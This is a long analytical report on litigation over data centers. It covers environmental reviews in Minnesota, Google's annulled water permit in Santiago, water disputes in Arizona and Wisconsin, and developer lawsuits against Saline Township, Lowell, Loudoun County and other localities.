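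The ruling's reasoning could matter more than its effect on Archer. The city and Archer had argued that later permits would protect the environment even if the worksheet lacked evidence, and the court rejected this. Other cities have similarly put off hard questions. Pine Island's AUAR, for example, recommended an updated noise assessment at a later design stage.

The court also held that MCEA had standing both in its own right and on behalf of its members. A statewide group that can sue in its own name doesn't have to find a suitable neighbor for every project, whereas the Digital Gateway plaintiffs needed one for every rezoning.

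### Lakeville and North Mankato: no data center to review

MCEA sued both cities in August 2025. It had found internal documents from each city that pointed to a data center, although neither city's AUAR identified the project as one.

After the suit began, North Mankato told MCEA that two companies had considered the site and neither had made a proposal. MCEA agreed to dismiss the case on terms that let it sue again if a data center appears.

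In Lakeville, both sides asked for a ruling without a trial, and the judge dismissed the case in May 2026. The data center there, which MCEA associated with the company Terawatt, had not reached the permit stage and seemed inactive. The judge warned that the city's avoidance of the subject "very well may limit the future applicability of this AUAR". If a developer submits a proposal for a data center, MCEA can argue that the AUAR does not cover it.

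Nothing in Anderson's account suggests that either company dropped its project because of MCEA or its lawsuits.

Lakeville and the first Pine Island order show that a court will help only during a short period. If a group sues soon after a city adopts a study, the judge may find that there is no project to consider or that construction is too far off to count as a threat. If the group waits until construction starts, the case may be moot. The best time to ask for an interim order is after the city grants a key permit and before construction starts. In Pine Island that period lasted several months, and MCEA got its order near the end of it.

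A plaintiff can also secure advance notice of construction, as MCEA did in Hermantown, where the developer promised not to start construction without giving MCEA enough notice to seek an injunction. That promise may not cover site preparation that any kind of development would need.

### Hermantown: a second study, then approval

In November 2025, MCEA and a residents' group, Stop the Hermantown Data Center, sued over an AUAR for "light industrial development" in Hermantown, just outside Duluth. In March 2026 the city announced that Google was behind the project. It then decided to update the AUAR, which it expected to take about seven months, and the plaintiffs agreed to put their suit on hold before the court had ruled.

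The city council planned to vote on the project on October 26, but the city canceled the meeting after protesters chanted for two hours. On October 30, soon after the update was due, the council heard four hours of public comment and unanimously approved a development agreement, a special use permit and a plan for decommissioning the site, as reported in MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026). Those were the last major local approvals the data center needed.

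By then, Google had given up a request for as much as $80 million in property tax breaks, agreed to monitor nearby private wells, and cut the plan from four buildings to three. The new plan still has 1.7 million square feet, down from 1.8 million in the original AUAR, so the change probably doesn't reduce its computing capacity much. One supporter at the meeting praised a $210 million decommissioning agreement, which he said would protect the city if Google abandoned the project.

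It is hard to tell how much of this came from the lawsuit, because Google was negotiating with the city while residents were protesting. The second study is the part most plausibly due to MCEA. When the council voted, three lawsuits were pending over the environmental review, how the city changed its zoning, and the ownership status of the land. Any of them might still delay construction, but Google now has its permit, and the plaintiffs may soon need to ask for an interim order.

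### Monticello: a vote and a hearing in the same week

Monticello was more open than the other AUAR cities. One of the two scenarios in its study was a data center, and the developer, Monticello Tech, did not hide its plans. MCEA sued in February 2026, alleging that the AUAR lacked specifics, including how much energy the data center would use. The city's *Environmental Reviews* page correctly stresses that an AUAR is "not a project approval", but the city cannot lawfully give final approval until it has completed an adequate review.

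The council postponed its November 30 vote on the 550-acre project, including its rezoning and conditional use permit, according to MPR News' *Monticello postpones vote on hyperscale data center* (2026). City officials said they needed to finish an annexation agreement with the developer and to study a letter from MCEA, which argued that the city had to revise the AUAR first. Luke Norquist, an attorney at MCEA, said the AUAR had underestimated the project's electricity use, which could eventually exceed that of Minneapolis. The council will probably vote on December 17. A Wright County judge was to hear MCEA's lawsuit on December 1, and Norquist did not expect an immediate decision.

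If the council approves the project before the judge rules, MCEA will be in roughly the same position as in Pine Island last spring, with a permit issued and a case unresolved. It could then ask for a restraining order, but with no nondisclosure agreement or secret client to cite, it would have to rely more on the discrepancy in the electricity figures.

The city has financial reasons to approve the data center. It expects at least $1.1 million a year in property taxes, and the developer would pay an estimated $83 million for water, sewer and road improvements. The city also has political reasons for caution. In November Mayor Lloyd Hilgart won re-election by 40 votes over Monica Primeau, who lives across the street from the site and objects to large data centers 300 feet from people's homes. His win meant Monticello did not have the kind of political turnover that ended the Digital Gateway.

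### Six cities and no statewide rule

MCEA would prefer statewide rules to fighting these cases one city at a time. In June, Horner (2026) wrote in *Minnesota Court Rules Faribault Data Center Review Violated the Law* that the Faribault decision alone would not stop other projects, and that the group would keep pressing for state rules in future legislative sessions. Norquist was still calling for "better rules of the road at the state level" when Monticello postponed its vote, so the legislature had evidently not adopted the rules MCEA wants.

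MCEA counts nearly 20 possible large data centers in Minnesota and estimates that ten of them would use as much electricity as all the state's households. The Pine Island settlement puts a state agency in charge of the environmental review for one. For other projects, the city that hopes to collect the property tax can still run the review. A court will examine that review only if someone sues before the deadline.

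## Water: Google in Santiago and disputes in the American West and Midwest

Water was one of several subjects that the cities had allegedly neglected in the Minnesota cases, but it decided the case in Santiago, Chile. Residents there challenged a planned Google data center in 2020, in what Batt calls one of the earliest environmental suits of this kind. In 2024 a court annulled part of the permit because nobody had properly studied what the project's wells would do to the local aquifer. Google has since switched to a cooling system that uses no water, and it no longer needs an environmental assessment. American disputes over water have tended to reach court as claims about other issues, such as public records or open meetings.

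### How a data center uses water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat. Many sites carry the heat away from the machines in a closed loop, a sealed circuit that reuses the same liquid and consumes very little. Most of the water use depends on how the heat then leaves the building.

A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water. Evaporating one liter absorbs roughly 0.67 kilowatt-hours, so a data center that shed 100 MW of heat this way would evaporate about 3.6 million liters (950,000 gallons) a day. It would need somewhat more water than that, because operators have to flush some out as minerals build up. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise a closed loop even if the building's cooling towers evaporate a lot of water.

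Dry cooling works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over the pipes. It avoids evaporation but uses more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when the grid may already be under strain. Generating the extra electricity can also consume water at a power plant elsewhere.

Some sites use much more water on a few days than on the rest. Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, gets its water from the nearby city of Racine, whose projections appear in Vernon Reporter's *Racine releases records showing Microsoft data center would use 8 million gallons*:

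| Stage | Peak day | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 234,000 gallons | 2.8 million gallons |
| Later phases | 702,000 gallons | 8.4 million gallons |

In both rows, annual use equals only about 12 days of peak use, so the campus probably relies on water mainly in the hottest weather. Its later peak of 2.7 million liters a day is above the 2 million that Arnold & Porter cite for a large data center, but its average over the year would be under 90,000 liters a day.

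Peak demand still matters because a water utility has to build pipes and pumps to meet it. Sarah Walling of the environmental group Clean Wisconsin told the Wisconsin Examiner that communities need to know the demand on the hottest, driest days and how much water will be used off site to generate a data center's electricity. Racine's figures include peak demand but not this off-site use.

### Google's wells in Cerrillos

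Google's Chilean subsidiary, Dataluna, submitted its plan for Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, in July 2019. It proposed two data center buildings with cooling towers, supplied with water from three wells on the site. The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court that later heard the case, gives the maximum flow as 169 liters a second. Pumping at that rate all year would take about 1.4 billion gallons, more than 160 times the projection for Mount Pleasant.

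Google would probably have used much less than 169 liters of water a second. Evaporating that much would remove about 400 MW of heat, over three times the backup generating capacity in Google's latest plan for the site. But Google used the 169-liter figure in its own modeling, so it was a fair basis for judging the project.

Chile requires a full environmental impact study if a project would cause significant harm. Otherwise the developer can file a shorter declaration, which must show why significant harm is unlikely. Google filed a declaration. A request for formal public participation failed a month later because it came too late.

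The national water directorate was doubtful at first. The aquifer had been under restrictions since 2005, and in November 2019 the directorate banned new pumping rights there because demand exceeded supply. On January 31, 2020, it said it could not dismiss a projected 60-centimeter drop in water levels as insignificant, and that Google had not supplied the information needed to avoid a full study.

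Four days later the state's Environmental Assessment Service (SEA) asked the directorate to clarify. On February 7 the directorate replied that there would apparently be no effects. Google had bought old pumping rights and moved them to Cerrillos, and no one had paid Chile's fee for unused rights on them since 2007. The directorate inferred that somebody had been pumping the water all along, so Google would only be taking over an existing use. It admitted that it had no field data to confirm this. A regional commission approved the project on February 24.

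Google's argument has some merit, because moving an old right does not increase the total that people are legally allowed to pump. It could still increase what they actually pump if the previous owners had used only part of their rights, and an unpaid fee is weak evidence of how much they used.

### The court case and the 2024 ruling

Residents asked SEA to withdraw the approval and, when it refused, sued on November 11, 2020. The municipality of Cerrillos filed its own claim. The court initially dismissed the residents' case over a defect in their lawyer's authorization, but Chile's Supreme Court ordered it to hear the claim. It also declined to suspend the permit during the case because it saw no imminent, irreparable harm.

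The court set a hearing for December 2021, but the parties asked for a 90-day pause. In February 2022, before the case was heard, Google proposed replacing the cooling towers with air-cooled units that would need no groundwater. SEA decided in June that this change did not require an assessment.

The municipality then dropped its claim, saying the project would no longer use groundwater for cooling. Roa Núñez (2026) reports in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* that thirteen residents also withdrew. That left one plaintiff, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, who, according to Google, had moved to another district. The hearing record lists lawyers for SEA and Google's subsidiary, but none for her.

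On February 26, 2024, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental still ruled in her favor, finding the water directorate's statements contradictory and poorly reasoned. The court accepted that no rule then required an assessment to consider climate change. But it held that SEA should have considered the worst case, including a changing climate, because central Chile had been in drought for more than a decade and the aquifer was already overcommitted.

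Google had argued that the air-cooled design made the question pointless. The court disagreed because SEA's 2022 decision had not amended the permit, which still allowed the wells. It partly annulled the permit, sent the assessment back to an earlier stage and barred construction until SEA completed it. The new assessment was to cover the effects of climate change on the aquifer "if appropriate", taking into account a possible change of cooling system. Google could therefore still try to satisfy the court with the air-cooled design it had already proposed.

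On September 17, 2024, Google said it would rework the $200 million project (Reuters, *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one*, 2024). "A new process will start from scratch," the company said in a statement quoted by CBS News.

Google had proposed air cooling two years before the ruling, while the suit was pending, which complicates the usual account that the ruling forced the company to give up water cooling. Given the timing, the suit probably influenced Google's choice, but the ruling itself only stopped Google from relying on the old permit.

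### Google returns without an assessment

Google returned in June 2026 with a plan for the same land at the same reported cost. By then Chile had changed its rules. The law firm Carey's *Dirección Ejecutiva del SEA publica criterio de evaluación* explains that data centers have no category of their own in the country's assessment system, so a project needs an assessment only if one of its parts passes a threshold. The 2019 plan had entered the system because of its high-voltage power line, and SEA then had to consider the water too.

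A decree published on January 21, 2026, raised two of these thresholds. OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) and Roa Núñez give the details:

| Part of the project | Old threshold | New threshold | Google's 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fuel | 80 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 695.9 tonnes of diesel |
| Power line | Over 23 kilovolts | Over 23 kilovolts and longer than 2 km | 400 meters long |

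The plan has nearly nine times as much diesel as the old limit allowed. Power plants above 3 MW need an assessment, and the plan's 44 generators total 120.25 MW. But SEA reasoned that the generators would run only as backup, and on October 16, 2026, it decided that the project did not need an assessment. The cooling comes from 63 air-cooled units that use no water.

Two Chilean environmental groups, OLCA and Mosacat, objected that Google should not be able to revive an annulled project through a simple inquiry to SEA. In August, they and others asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. In their letter, they note that the decree multiplied the limits for storing fuel but didn't change those for producing it, and that storage is the only one of these activities that data centers carry out. This is good evidence that the change suited the industry,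 but not that the old limit was sensible, since stored diesel does much less harm than diesel burned daily in an engine.

The groups have since turned to other harms. In November they warned a committee of Santiago's regional council about noise, heat and the risk of diesel leaking into the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). These concerns are reasonable, and without an assessment Google does not have to address them in a public study.

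As of mid-November 2026, the data center was still only a plan, more than six and a half years after its first approval. The lawsuit does not explain all of the delay, because the permit remained in force until February 2024, and it is unclear why Google did not build during those four years. SEA's decision is not a building permit, so Google still needs the ordinary approvals.

*Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026) reports that the case has become a model for other communities, and counts 36 data centers operating in Chile and 34 more planned. The mayor of Puente Alto, another part of greater Santiago, wants a full study of a data center there and says he does not want a repeat of Cerrillos, where SEA did not require such a study (CNN Chile, *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos*).

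### Why American neighbors seldom have a water claim

The Chilean court could examine Google's wells because they were part of the project under assessment. An American data center that buys water from a city utility usually has no wells of its own. The utility already holds the water rights or permits it needs, so there is often no new government decision about water for a neighbor to challenge.

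Other parts of the law don't help much. In western states, people who hold water rights can generally object if a new use would leave them short, but households on city water normally hold no such rights. A neighbor may also lack standing, because a larger draw on a city's supply affects all the city's customers in much the same way. The Clean Water Act regulates pollution, not water consumption, and a data center that sends its wastewater to the city sewer may not need its own discharge permit.

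Neighbors have a better chance if the utility must apply for more water, or if the company drills wells that could lower the water level in theirs. A state with a "little NEPA" statute may also require a study that covers water. Elsewhere, the best time to object is before the city agrees to supply the site. A city usually has to serve customers within its limits on equal terms, but it has more freedom to refuse service to land outside them.

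### Project Blue: the city refuses and the state approves

Beale Infrastructure plans to build Project Blue, a data center campus, on 290 acres southeast of Tucson, Arizona. On June 17, 2025, Pima County rezoned the land and agreed to sell it, on condition that Tucson annex it, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*. Annexation would have given the campus city water. The developer promised to be "net water positive", meaning it would pay for projects to replace every gallon it consumed.

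Hundreds of residents came to public meetings to oppose Project Blue, and in August the city council voted unanimously against it. Council member Dahl wrote in *Position on Project Blue* that "data centers do not belong in the Sonoran Desert."

Beale kept the site. It told the county that the annexation condition protected the buyer, so only Beale could waive it, the Arizona Daily Star reported. It also switched to an air-cooled design, which it said it had developed with the county board. The land sale closed on December 24, 2025.

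The No Desert Data Center Coalition sued the county soon afterward over alleged violations of Arizona's open meeting law, not over water, according to AZ Luminaria's *Project Blue opponents sue Pima County over alleged open meeting law violations* (2026). The suit alleges that county staff misled the public before the planning commission and the county board acted on the rezoning, according to Murphy, who covers Arizona construction. Arizona law can void a decision made at an unlawful meeting, although a public body can often ratify it later at a lawful one. The case therefore resembles the Digital Gateway case more than the Cerrillos case.

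On April 24, 2026, Tucson's utility revoked a construction meter for the Project Blue data center after finding that a contractor had used two acre-feet of city water, about one Olympic swimming pool (Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*). In May, the Arizona Department of Water Resources approved two wells for a company tied to the project's developer.

The Arizona law firm Gammage & Burnham explains how this was possible:

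1. A 1980 state law restricts new pumping in areas where people were draining the groundwater fastest, including Tucson's.
2. The law preserved pumping rights that already existed. Owners can sell some of these "grandfathered" rights separately from the land.
3. With the department's approval, the buyer can pump from a new well elsewhere in the same area.
4. The department checks that the rights are valid and that the wells meet its rules. It does not consider whether the project is a good use of water.

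Arizona's well-known requirement of a 100-year water supply doesn't apply either, because it covers housing subdivisions.

Project Blue's three pumping rights allow it to use 96.5 acre-feet (about 31 million gallons) a year, and the developer says it will use far less. Moving old pumping rights to a new site is almost exactly what Google did in Santiago. The Chilean court required a study of how the pumping would affect the aquifer, whereas Arizona's review of the wells did not cover the project's wider effects.

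The council's vote probably helped persuade Beale to adopt air cooling, since a campus designed to use city water would have needed another large supply. But the city also lost the chance to put the developer's replacement promise into an annexation agreement. By January 2026 much of the argument had moved to electricity. Arizona's attorney general was opposing a rate increase of nearly 14 percent sought by Tucson Electric Power, which had agreed to supply the campus, and the utility accused critics of misleading the public about that agreement (Deseret News' *Tuscon fights back against data center proposal* (2026)).

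### Wisconsin: suing for the figures

In February 2025, the group Milwaukee Riverkeeper asked the city of Racine for its water-use projections for Microsoft. The group was still waiting on September 15, when the nonprofit law center Midwest Environmental Advocates sued the city for the records under Wisconsin's public records law (Midwest Environmental Advocates, *Environmental Groups Sue City of Racine for Public Records on Water Use*, 2025). Racine released the projections two days later.

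The City of Racine (2025) said the request had needed extra review while it worked with Microsoft and others. That may be true, but the city responded two days after the lawsuit was filed, following a seven-month wait, which suggests that the lawsuit prompted the response.

A records suit cannot stop construction or change a cooling system, but it is cheap and can supply evidence for a later case, as the emails from Pine Island did in Minnesota. It can also help the company. Before the release, residents could not tell whether Microsoft would use 8 million gallons a year or 800 million.

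The same law center later sued Wisconsin's Public Service Commission for denying a records request on confidentiality grounds, according to Midwest Environmental Advocates' *Complaint Filed after Public Service Commission Denies Records Request, Claims Confidentiality*. The group also cites research from Virginia that found at least 80 percent of local governments dealing with data center proposals had signed nondisclosure agreements.

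In July 2026 the law center sued Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources on behalf of the Sierra Club over a campus that Vantage Data Centers is developing in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee (The Daily Cardinal's *Sierra Club challenges environmental review for proposed Wisconsin AI data center* (2026)). The Sierra Club argues that the project's effects on water, energy and air call for a full environmental impact statement. It asked the court to block the project's air permit until the department prepares one, according to Ozaukee Press' *Lawsuit filed over data center pollution permit*.

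The plaintiffs allege that the department had planned to require the statement but decided not to after Vantage said it would "kill the project", News From The States reported. If the records support this, the case will resemble the Pine Island case.

### Redesign more often than cancellation

Lawyers and developers might reasonably expect a water dispute to end in a new cooling system and not in an empty field. These four projects give that idea some support:

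| Project | Water in question, gallons a year | Main action by opponents or officials | Change in cooling | Effect on construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerrillos | 1.4 billion at maximum flow | Suit over environmental assessment | Towers to air | Barred in 2024; no new assessment required since October 2026 |
| Project Blue | 31 million allowed | City refused water; later suit over open meetings | To air | Developer going ahead |
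| Mount Pleasant | 8.4 million projected | Suit for records | None known | None sought |
| Port Washington | Not given | Suit over environmental review | None known | Suit filed in July 2026 |

Neither project that changed its cooling has been abandoned, and no water dispute has permanently stopped any of the four. But only the Cerrillos redesign followed a lawsuit; the Tucson redesign followed a political decision. Cerrillos also counts partly against the claim, because the court barred construction there. One lawsuit is too few to establish how often such suits lead to a redesign or block construction.

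The pattern is still economically plausible. Engineers can eliminate most of a site's water use, but not its effect on a rural view or a battlefield. Suppose dry cooling took an extra 5 percent of the electricity at a 500 MW site that could not get more from the grid. The company would have 25 MW less for computing, and would take 30 years to lose as much as the 750 megawatt-years lost in an 18-month delay. A company that expects a long fight over water therefore has good reason to switch to dry cooling early.

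## Lawsuits by developers against towns and counties

Developers sue when a local government rejects a data center, and zoning law gives them some strong arguments. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board rejected a data center in September 2025, and the developer sued two days later. Within five weeks of the rejection, a court-approved settlement let the project go ahead.

### Saline Township changes its answer

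Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. Related Digital, a branch of the real estate firm Related Companies, wanted 575 acres of farmland there and planned to build a data center on about 250 of them. Planet Detroit describes the data center as a 1.4 GW, $7 billion project for Oracle and OpenAI. OpenAI has presented the site as part of Stargate, its program of very large data centers, which makes it a frontier AI project.

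The Saline Township board voted 4–1 against the rezoning on September 10, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Its treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire and emergency services were not ready for it. On September 12, the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued the township in Washtenaw County Circuit Court. The board voted 4–1 on October 1 to have its attorney negotiate a settlement, as Sheldon reported in *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*. The settlement became a court judgment on October 15.

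The refusal therefore did OpenAI very little harm. If it had delayed the project by the full 35 days between the first vote and the judgment, OpenAI would have lost about 134 megawatt-years. The actual loss was probably smaller, because Related Digital still planned to start work that fall.

### The exclusionary zoning claim

The plaintiffs accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which their complaint described as a community "unreasonably" shutting out a legitimate land use. They said the Michigan Constitution forbids it. Michigan's zoning statute similarly bars local governments from completely prohibiting a lawful use if there is a demonstrated need for it in the community or the surrounding area. The ban does not apply where there is no suitable location for the use.

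David Landry, one of the township's lawyers, told residents that the plaintiffs had evidence for their claim. Data centers are legal, and the need for them could reasonably include all of Washtenaw County, not just the township's own residents, The Sun Times News reported. Developers had proposed data centers in three of the county's communities, which made it hard to argue that nobody there wanted one.

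The township's other lawyer, Fred Lucas, blamed its predicament largely on its lack of industrial areas. A town with an industrial district can refuse a data center on farmland and point to a more suitable site, but Saline Township had no such site. It could still have made a respectable argument that no location in the township was appropriate, given its farms and small fire service, but no judge ever considered that defense.

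A rural township can thus be more exposed to these lawsuits than a city because it never planned for industry. The usual precaution is to choose a place for data centers, with strict conditions, before a developer arrives. Officials in Mason, another Michigan community, began work on such an ordinance in late 2025. One council member, Elaine Ferris, then faced a recall election over a vote she said was meant to protect the city, according to Bridge Michigan's *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (2026). The outlet counted at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities who faced recall efforts over data centers, although apparently only the effort against Ferris reached the November ballot.

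### Why the township settled

The complaint did not initially ask for money, but the plaintiffs' lawyer warned that it might later. Lucas told residents that a court had recently ordered a township in northern Michigan to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute. He called that outcome "rare, but it's not impossible." A judgment of that size would equal about $22,000 per resident of Saline Township. Insurance might not have covered it, because local government policies often exclude or limit land use claims.

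The township would also have had to pay for its defense, with a real chance that a judge would allow the data center anyway. In that case, Lucas said, it would have lost the protections it could get by settling. The main terms were:

- Related Digital would pay $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects.
- The data center would use no water for cooling and would have its own well and waste treatment.
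- Noise from the site could not exceed 55 decibels.
- About 200 acres of the site would remain farmland, open space or wetland.
- The developer would set up a fund for decommissioning and would not expand the facility.

The conditions are substantial, and the fire money addressed one of Zink's objections. But the $14 million in payments is only 0.2 percent of the project's cost. Lucas called the deal "the lesser of two evils." Tim Bruneau, a resident who had called the lawsuit "bullying", thought the township should have asked for much more or refused to settle.

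It is hard to say whether the board gave in too easily. A small risk of a ruinous judgment can justify settling even with a fairly strong defense, and the plaintiffs' case was not weak. But Related Digital had reason to pay to avoid delay, so the township may have had more bargaining power than it used.

### What a consent judgment does

The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge signs and enters as the court's decision. Either side can ask the court to enforce it, and a newly elected board can't simply repeal it as it might an ordinance.

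A consent judgment can replace the ordinary rezoning process for a developer. A notice error can undo a rezoning, as it did for the Digital Gateway, and Michigan voters can petition for a referendum on a township rezoning. In Saline Township, the board held a public meeting about the proposed settlement, but the judgment, rather than a rezoning, authorized the data center.

In January 2026 the board updated its zoning map to match the judgment. ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported that this frustrated residents because it blocked a referendum. Related Digital said claims of an improper rezoning were "100% false", since a rezoning would have required extensive notice and hearings, which residents felt they had missed.

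### Residents try to reopen the case

Kathryn Haushalter, who owns land nearby, asked the court to let her join the closed case so she could try to have the judgment set aside. Her lawyer, Robby Dube, argued that the settlement was a form of conditional rezoning, which the township's ordinance barred. He also said the board had violated Michigan's Open Meetings Act by voting in a closed session to settle.

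In early 2026, Judge Julia Owdziej refused to let Haushalter intervene. She said that nobody has a right to intervene in a closed case and that Haushalter had waited several months too long. A video showed that the board had voted in public, although the minutes suggested a closed vote. According to The Sun Times News, Haushalter's filings also made the narrower complaint that the board never publicly approved the final wording. This complaint is stronger, because the board voted on October 1, two weeks before the judgment, when the lawyers still had terms to negotiate.

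By the time of the hearing, the developers had paid the utility DTE Energy a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and ordered $2 billion in specialized equipment, their lawyer said. He argued that utilities, contractors and lenders had relied on the judgment. Each month of delay strengthened that argument, so neighbors who want to oppose a settlement like this need to do so before the judge signs it. In this case, they had 14 days after the board's vote.

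Haushalter and other residents filed a separate suit on January 28, asking for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes officials perform a legal duty. They alleged that the township had skipped a required hearing on temporary structures and fencing, and that its clerk had refused to publish notice of the zoning map change. In August, after the township board approved a property tax abatement for the project, a resident and her attorney took the matter to the State Tax Commission (Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026)). Related Digital had estimated that the township would receive at least $1.6 million a year in tax revenue through 2039, but it is unclear whether that figure accounted for the abatement.

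None of this stopped the project. As of August 21, 2026, the campus was under construction and due to be finished in 2027.

### Lowell: a deal with the city and an order for the neighbors

Markley Group runs a 352,000-square-foot data center in a former spaghetti factory in Lowell, Massachusetts, surrounded by homes. The company says the site is much smaller than the hyperscale facilities used for AI, and that its customers include medical providers and public educational institutions. The case is relevant here mainly for its legal issues.

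In March 2026 the city council unanimously banned new data centers and expansions for 360 days. Markley sued and reached an agreement that let it continue with expansion plans made before the ban, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH. Many states protect a developer's "vested rights" to finish a project that already had permits when the rules changed, so an exemption for earlier plans would be a natural compromise.

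On August 10, Judge C. William Barrett stopped Markley from installing four more diesel generators. His order came in a suit by residents against Markley and the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection, which had approved the company's air permit. The residents say the department did not properly consider how much pollution their neighborhood already had. The department had rejected their appeal, saying they lacked standing. Markley says a full record will show that the department was right.

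The two results are compatible because they concern different approvals:

| | Moratorium case | Air permit case |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Markley | Residents |
| Main defendant | City of Lowell | State environmental department |
| Approval in dispute | City permission to expand | State permission to pollute |
| Result | Agreement exempting earlier plans | Four generators on hold |

The city could drop its own objection to the expansion, but it could not settle the residents' claims or change the state's permit. A developer who defeats a moratorium may therefore still face every other challenge to the same building.

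The order suspends only the part of the permit that covers the four generators, so the existing data center can keep running, according to *Court Orders Markley to Pause Lowell Data Center Expansion* (2026) by the Conservation Law Foundation, which helps represent the residents. Because these are backup generators, the order would limit computing only if Markley needed them before it could open new space to customers. The wider permit challenge was still pending after the order, and Markley also faced a class action over noise.

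### Loudoun County: suing over the grid

Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, and its board has started to reject more proposals for new ones. Key (2026) reported on December 4 that two companies had sued the county and its board over denied data center and substation applications.

Two companies have sued Loudoun County, according to Voltgrid News' *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (2026), which relays reporting by the local paper Loudoun Now. Quantum Park LLC is seeking $184 million after the county board voted 7–2 on October 20 against enlarging its building envelope, the space in which it may build, on a campus the county had already approved. Ox LLC is seeking $160 million, apparently over a substation the board rejected on September 15. The two claims add up to $344 million, not the $334 million in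 the headline.

In both decisions, the board cited its comprehensive plan and strain on the electrical grid. A substation converts high-voltage power to a level the buildings can use, so refusing one can stop a data center that has every other approval. The board worried that new substations would attract more large users and require more transmission lines.

Supervisor Kristen Umstattd told constituents that paying both claims would equal a 20 percent increase in their real estate tax bills. She had voted against the Quantum Park refusal, so she had reason to emphasize its possible cost, but the claims are large even for Loudoun, together equaling about 31 percent of the $1.1 billion annual operating budget she cited.

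The companies may have trouble winning damages. Virginia courts generally uphold a zoning decision if reasonable people could disagree about it, and a strained grid is a plausible reason to deny a request. A plaintiff seeking damages usually has to show that the government violated a property or constitutional right, and a company may not have a right to expand. No court had ruled on either claim by early December.

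### How other developers have fared

No complete count of developers' lawsuits seems to exist. Arnold & Porter found in August 2026 that none of the moratorium challenges it surveyed had reached a decision on the merits, although some had led to settlements or the repeal of a moratorium.

The quickest repeal was in Hill County, Texas, which in May 2026 paused data centers for up to a year. RCM Hill sued for $100 million. The company had spent nearly $1 million on a planned 1,235 MW data center and had contracts to buy more than $80 million of land, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The commissioners ended the moratorium two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a checklist for developers, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The court case then ended. Governor Greg Abbott later paused data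 center approvals across Texas. It is unclear whether that affects the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

Other local governments have not given in as quickly. In New Jersey, Hexa Builders sued Monroe Township for banning data centers and rejecting a million-square-foot one, alleging among other things that the township had violated the company's free speech rights (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck says developers sued two New Jersey townships within a month, and that one suit seeks more than $300 million.

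| Place | What the developer challenged | Size | Money sought | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | Refused rezoning | 1.4 GW | None at first | Settled; under construction |
| Lowell, Massachusetts | Moratorium | 352,000 sq ft (existing) | Not given | Settled; earlier plans exempt |
| Hill County, Texas | Moratorium | 1,235 MW | $100 million | Moratorium repealed; case dismissed |
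| Monroe Township, New Jersey | Ban and refused application | 1 million sq ft | Not given | Moved to federal court |
| Gibraltar, Michigan | Moratorium | 100 MW | Not given | Suit reported in August 2026 |
| Loudoun County (Quantum Park) | Refused expansion | Not given | $184 million | No ruling |
| Loudoun County (Ox) | Refused substation | Not given | $160 million | No ruling |

In all three lawsuits with a known result, the developer got most of what it wanted without a judge deciding who was right. These results are a poor guide to how the other lawsuits will end, because local governments with a weak defense or little money tend to settle first.

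### Does the cost of a lawsuit favor developers?

Dube, the lawyer for the Saline Township residents, thinks developers target communities that can't afford to fight a lawsuit. "They see vulnerable communities, they move in," he said, and "they sue them if they don't bend."

A county that loses to a developer may have to pay damages, whereas one that loses to residents usually only has to vote again. Many developers therefore allege violations of due process or equal protection, and those who win such claims can usually make the local government pay their legal fees as well. Some also allege a regulatory taking, a restriction so severe that the government must compensate the owner.

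Defending a lawsuit is a much greater financial burden for a small community. InsideNoVa's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026) reports that the county's bill for the Digital Gateway litigation was $1.72 million. That came to less than $4 per resident, whereas the same bill in Saline Township would have been about $755 per resident.

But the township and Hill County also had legal problems that more money would not have solved. The township had no industrial land. Hill County's attorney had warned the commissioners before the suit that Texas counties might not have the power to impose a moratorium. Richer governments with the same legal problems might have settled too.

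A legal expert told Planet Detroit that moratoria typically hold up in court and that the developer's suit over Gibraltar's moratorium may be an attempt to bring the city to the negotiating table (*Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* (2026)). The Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that building moratoria lasting 32 months in total were not automatically a taking, so a one-year pause is fairly safe from that claim.

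The threat of lawsuits has not stopped local governments from restricting data centers. The National League of Cities found at least 76 that had tried a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Loudoun's supervisors adopted a 12-month pause in November despite receiving threatening letters before the vote. But lawsuits may change the kind of restriction officials choose. After Hill County repealed its pause, K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026) told developers to expect local governments to replace outright bans with procedural requirements.

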